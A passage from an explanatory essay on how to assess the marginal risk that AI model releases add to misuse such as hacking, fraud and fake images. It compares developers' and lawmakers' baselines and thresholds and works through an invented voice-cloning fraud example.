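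For these newer abilities, the gap can also be measured in time. If open-weight models match a new hacking ability after six months, safeguards can delay determined attackers by at most six months. That delay could prevent a lot of harm if software companies use it to find and fix the flaws attackers would have exploited. It would do less against romance fraud, which exploits people's trust in strangers rather than flaws that a software update can fix.

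## What should a marginal-risk assessment compare AI with?

A marginal-risk assessment should compare a new AI model with what its likely users would do if the developer withheld it. The choice of comparison can decide the result. A chatbot that explains how to pick a lock greatly helps a burglar who would otherwise know nothing, but gives almost no help to one who could watch a video of the same thing. The assessment should also report how much risk AI has added since a fixed date, because many small increases can add up to a large one.

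*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model adds little risk if it only lets people do what they can already do cheaply with other tools, but finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with those tools.

### Six steps for open-weight models

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for making the comparison. They adapted it from threat modelling, in which computer security specialists write down who might attack a system, how they would do it and what would stop them. For each kind of misuse, an assessor would:

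1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this misuse already happens without open-weight models.
3. List the existing defences, both technical ones such as spam filters and legal ones.
4. Look for evidence of what open-weight models add, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition, including with AI.
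6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Existing defences can offset much of a model's apparent danger. A model that writes phishing emails adds little risk if filters catch its emails as often as human-written ones.

One of the two cases Kapoor and colleagues worked through was the use of AI to search for flaws in software. Individuals, small groups and states all had reasons to do this, and they already had automated tools, including "fuzzers", which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks. Defenders could use the same tools, and companies paid people who reported flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open-weight models, and they expected AI to help defenders test their own software. They judged the marginal risk low, assuming defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in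 using them.

They also doubted that closed models were much safer in this case. A company can monitor how people use a closed model, but a request to find a flaw in a program may look the same whether it comes from a criminal or the program's owner.

The other case was fake sexual images. People had long made them with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had used older AI techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. A nonprofit helped platforms remove known images, but the software was already widespread. Open-weight models made the problem worse because one user could adapt a model to depict a particular person, and people without expertise could then use it. Many of these models could run on a phone or laptop, so nobody could realistically stop them spreading. Websites could still remove versions built to make such images. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal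 risk was considerable.

They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six couldn't establish by themselves that open-weight models had increased the risk to society, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

That verdict describes the evidence in February 2024. By autumn 2026 the NCSC was reporting real attacks that used cheap open-weight models, which is evidence Kapoor and colleagues lacked. Their assumption about defenders also looks weaker. The attackers exploited well-known weaknesses, which shows that many organisations had not used their tools well.

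Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits against the risks. An assessor who adds the benefits has to measure them against the same baseline as the risks. If a developer compares a voice model's risks with those of today's tools, but its benefits with a world that has no synthetic voices, release will look better than it is.

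### How companies and laws choose a baseline

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines a fixed baseline with a moving one. To be tracked, a danger must, among other things, be "net new", meaning that the same people couldn't cause the harm as widely or as cheaply using only existing tools (such as those available in 2021) without frontier AI. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what unlimited access to 2021 tools would provide. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* for its criteria.

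When OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are strong enough, it also considers the risk from other companies' models. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must say so publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but they could still let it weaken its safeguards almost to the rival's level. For example, if safeguards were scored out of 100 and a rival scored 50, a company could drop from 90 to 51 if it judged that this would make little difference to overall risk.

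In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator thezvi objects that the framework covers only dangers that meet all of OpenAI's criteria, including "net new". Another criterion is severity, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fake nudes and most fraud fall outside this definition, and OpenAI handles such harms through other policies.

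The framework was still in use in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave a model the top rating for hacking for the first time. But OpenAI had promised two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), to revise the framework.

Google compares hacking risk with a world without generative AI, according to Anterola and colleagues, who quote the September 2025 version of its rules. A model crosses Google's threshold if it would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's hacking threshold describes what a model can do, such as automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and has no baseline tied to a date. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google's.

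A threshold without a clear comparison can be hard to apply. Anterola and colleagues write that Anthropic's rules in April 2026 referred to models that would "significantly help" people make catastrophic new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic admitted that many existing models already did this in the literal sense, but said that a literal reading didn't match the danger it had in mind. It had updated the threshold by August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

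California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A company therefore can't claim this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same information.

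The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies define their own risk tiers, so they largely choose the baseline themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both the code and SB 53, keeps 2021 as the baseline for novices making biological or chemical weapons. But its lowest tier covers models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines, without specifying a date. Search engines now include AI, so a model that is little better than a 2026 search engine but much better than the tools of 2021 could fit both descriptions.

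### A common threshold for hacking

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed minimum thresholds that would apply to every company and that outsiders could check. For hacking, they convert the companies' different thresholds into the harm AI would add to the baseline in a year. They then adjust the result for how the developer releases the model. The adjustment is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers. It is lower if the developer restricts access and can be higher for an open-weight model, because people can copy it and remove its safeguards.

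They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion in harm a year. To bring that harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level. These numbers and the inputs behind them are only illustrative.

The baseline is also uncertain. It is based on Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate of $500 billion a year, published in early 2026. Many criminals were already using AI by then, so a figure meant to represent a world without AI may include some of the harm AI caused.

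The calculation also excludes defenders' use of AI. About $50 billion of the added harm comes from simple attacks such as phishing, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI works best. Even if defenders prevented all of that, about $18 billion would remain.

Their lowest proposed threshold doesn't depend on these dollar estimates. It would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards if its model completed the AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack at least once in a fixed number of attempts. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, completed it in two of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released the same month, completed it in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later evaluation. OpenAI added safeguards under its own rules, but Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking that could have required it to.

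A test like this is much easier to check than an estimate of harm. But it would apply to the tenth model with the ability just as it would to the first, even if the tenth added almost nothing. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number.

### Three baselines for the same model

Suppose a country would have 1,000 victims of a certain fraud this year if AI did not exist. With today's tools, including existing AI models, it would have 1,300. A company plans to release a model that would raise the number to 1,400. If the company withheld the model, a rival would probably release a similar one within six months, and there would be 1,350 victims.

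| Baseline | Victims without the release | Victims added | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 400 | How much to spend on protecting people from AI-assisted fraud |
| Today's tools, including other models | 1,300 | 100 | How much extra fraud banks and police should prepare for |
| This model withheld | 1,350 | 50 | Whether to release this model |

The figure of 400 is a poor guide to whether the company should release its model, because other models account for 300 of those victims. The figure of 100 is a better guide, but it holds only if nothing else changes during the year.

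Comparing release with withholding fits the company's decision best, but it depends on a forecast of what rivals will do. The company has an interest in believing that a rival will soon catch up. If the rival needed two more years, withholding the model would prevent all 100 cases this year. An open-weight release could also help the rival catch up, since the rival's engineers could study and build on the model. If the company assumed the rival would be ready in six months either way, it would then underestimate the harm of release.

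### How small increases add up

A moving baseline can hide a large increase in risk. Suppose the risk starts at 100 and five successive models each raise it by 10 percent of its current level.

| Release | Risk afterwards | Increase over the previous release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
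| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |

If companies had to add safeguards whenever a release raised risk by more than 15 percent, none of these releases would require them. Yet together the releases raise risk by 61 percent, even if every company measures its own contribution correctly. If all the companies had measured risk against the original baseline, the second release would have crossed the limit.

The usual reply is that comparing a new model with a fixed early baseline attributes harm to the model that it did not add. If a sixth model were no more dangerous than the fifth, an assessor using the original baseline would still report a 61 percent increase, even though withholding the sixth model would not prevent any misuse, because anyone who wanted to misuse it could use the fifth.

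This is a good argument against holding the sixth developer responsible for the whole increase, but the increase is still real. An assessor should therefore report both the increase from each release and the total. The developer needs to know what its own release adds, while a regulator needs the total because it can set rules for all developers at once. If the limit on the total were 40 percent, the fourth release would exceed it. The regulator could then require stronger safeguards from all four developers, though it could not recall any models already released with open weights.

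A fixed baseline also becomes harder to measure every year. To recreate the conditions of 2021, researchers would have to take AI away from people who may have spent years learning with it. Some participants may break the rules, as a few did in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Testing the same old open-weight model alongside each new one would provide a stable reference point, because a downloaded model doesn't change. It would not replace a comparison with people who have no AI.

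### A procedure based on criminology

Kapoor and colleagues' steps help an assessor decide what evidence to look for, but not how to turn it into a number of victims. Criminologists' work on displacement suggests starting with the offenders, because people with different motives and alternatives respond differently to the same opportunity. An assessor could proceed as follows:

1. Name the actors, and group together those with similar aims, skills and resources.
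2. List what each group would do without the model. The alternatives include other AI models, older methods, different crimes and giving up.
3. Measure how well people like them perform with the best alternative, and then with the new model.
4. Estimate how many would switch to the model, how many would do more harm with it, and how many would start offending because of it.
5. Report a range for the added harm and a total since a fixed date.

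Uplift trials help measure marginal risk, but many compare AI with the internet alone. If a fraudster already uses an open-weight model, the comparison should include that model.

### An example: a new voice-cloning model

Suppose a company wants to release an open-weight model that can copy a voice from ten seconds of audio. An assessor looks at fraud in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. In this invented country, 4,000 people a year lose money to it. Gangs that clone voices with an older open-weight model defraud 2,000 of them. The other 2,000 are defrauded by 500 people who work alone and don't clone voices.

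The gangs' best alternative is the model they already have, which needs several minutes of clear audio. Researchers test how often volunteers mistake each model's copy of a relative's voice for the real one. They make this mistake 20 percent more often with the new model. The gangs may gain less than this, because some people who believe the voice still won't pay. The assessor estimates the gangs would find 10 percent more victims, with a range from zero to 20 percent.

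For fraudsters who work alone, the assessment should compare the new model with an ordinary phone call, because most of them found the older model too much trouble to use. The assessor expects 20 percent of these fraudsters (range 10 to 40 percent) to adopt the new model, and expects each adopter to defraud six people a year (range five to eight) instead of four.

The assessor also expects 50 newcomers, with a range of zero to 300. Each would add two victims a year, not counting people someone else would have defrauded anyway.

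| Source of added victims | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs replacing their older model | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| Lone callers who start cloning voices | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 100 | 600 |
| Total | 50 | 500 | 1,800 |

The release would therefore increase the number of victims by 12.5 percent, with a range of about 1 to 45 percent. The ends of the range are unlikely because every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction.

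These figures compare the new model with today's tools. If a rival were going to release a similar model halfway through the year, withholding this one would prevent about 250 cases instead of 500, assuming the harm was spread evenly over the year. If there would have been 3,400 victims without any voice cloning, the older model added 600, and the new one would bring the cumulative number of added victims to about 1,100, with a range from 650 to 2,400.

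Breaking the total down by group also shows what the assessor most needs to find out. The high estimate is 1,300 victims above the central one, and lone callers account for 600 of those and newcomers for another 500. Interviewing convicted fraudsters about why they don't clone voices might therefore be more useful than further tests of how realistic the model sounds.

If the company argues that better defences would make the release safe, the assessor should count those defences in the model's favour only if they would not have been introduced otherwise. Suppose banks could stop 40 percent of this fraud by holding large payments to new recipients for a day. With both the new model and the delay, there would be 2,700 victims, compared with 4,000 now. But banks could introduce the delay without the new model, which would reduce the number to 2,400, so the model would still add 300 victims.

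The assessment also needs updating after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a comparison made at release doesn't show how much harm will follow, because users can modify the model and weaken its safeguards. Before releasing the voice model's weights, the company could offer the model through its own servers and see how people misuse it. This test would probably underestimate the misuse of an open-weight version, but the company could still withdraw the model if the results were bad.

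### Can anyone forecast how many people will offend?

Sceptics can object that the procedure only makes guesses look precise, because nobody can predict people's motives or count future offenders. Past forecasts support their doubts. In the December 2025 ransomware study, the simulated experts' highest estimate of annual damage was almost 200 times their lowest. Forecasters also greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the biology laboratory, both with and without AI.

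If a developer refuses to estimate the number of newcomers and counts only existing offenders, it is assuming that there will be no newcomers. That would have been a bad assumption for undressing apps.

An assessor can often avoid a precise forecast by working out how many newcomers would change the decision. Suppose the company would keep the voice model on its own servers if an open release added more than 800 victims a year. In the central estimate, existing offenders add 400, so newcomers would have to add more than 400. At two victims each, that would take more than 200 newcomers, or about one person in 250,000 in a country of 50 million. The assessor then only has to judge whether the number of newcomers would exceed 200, and can draw on earlier cases such as the Kia thefts. If the answer is unclear, the company knows its decision depends on a guess and can release the model more cautiously.

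This approach works less well for mass-casualty weapons. If each attempted biological attack killed 100 people on average, one additional attempt every ten years would kill an average of ten people a year. Nobody can forecast motives well enough to rule out one additional attempt in a decade. Developers therefore have good reason to base their thresholds for these weapons on what a model would enable a person to do, without waiting for an estimate of how many people would try.
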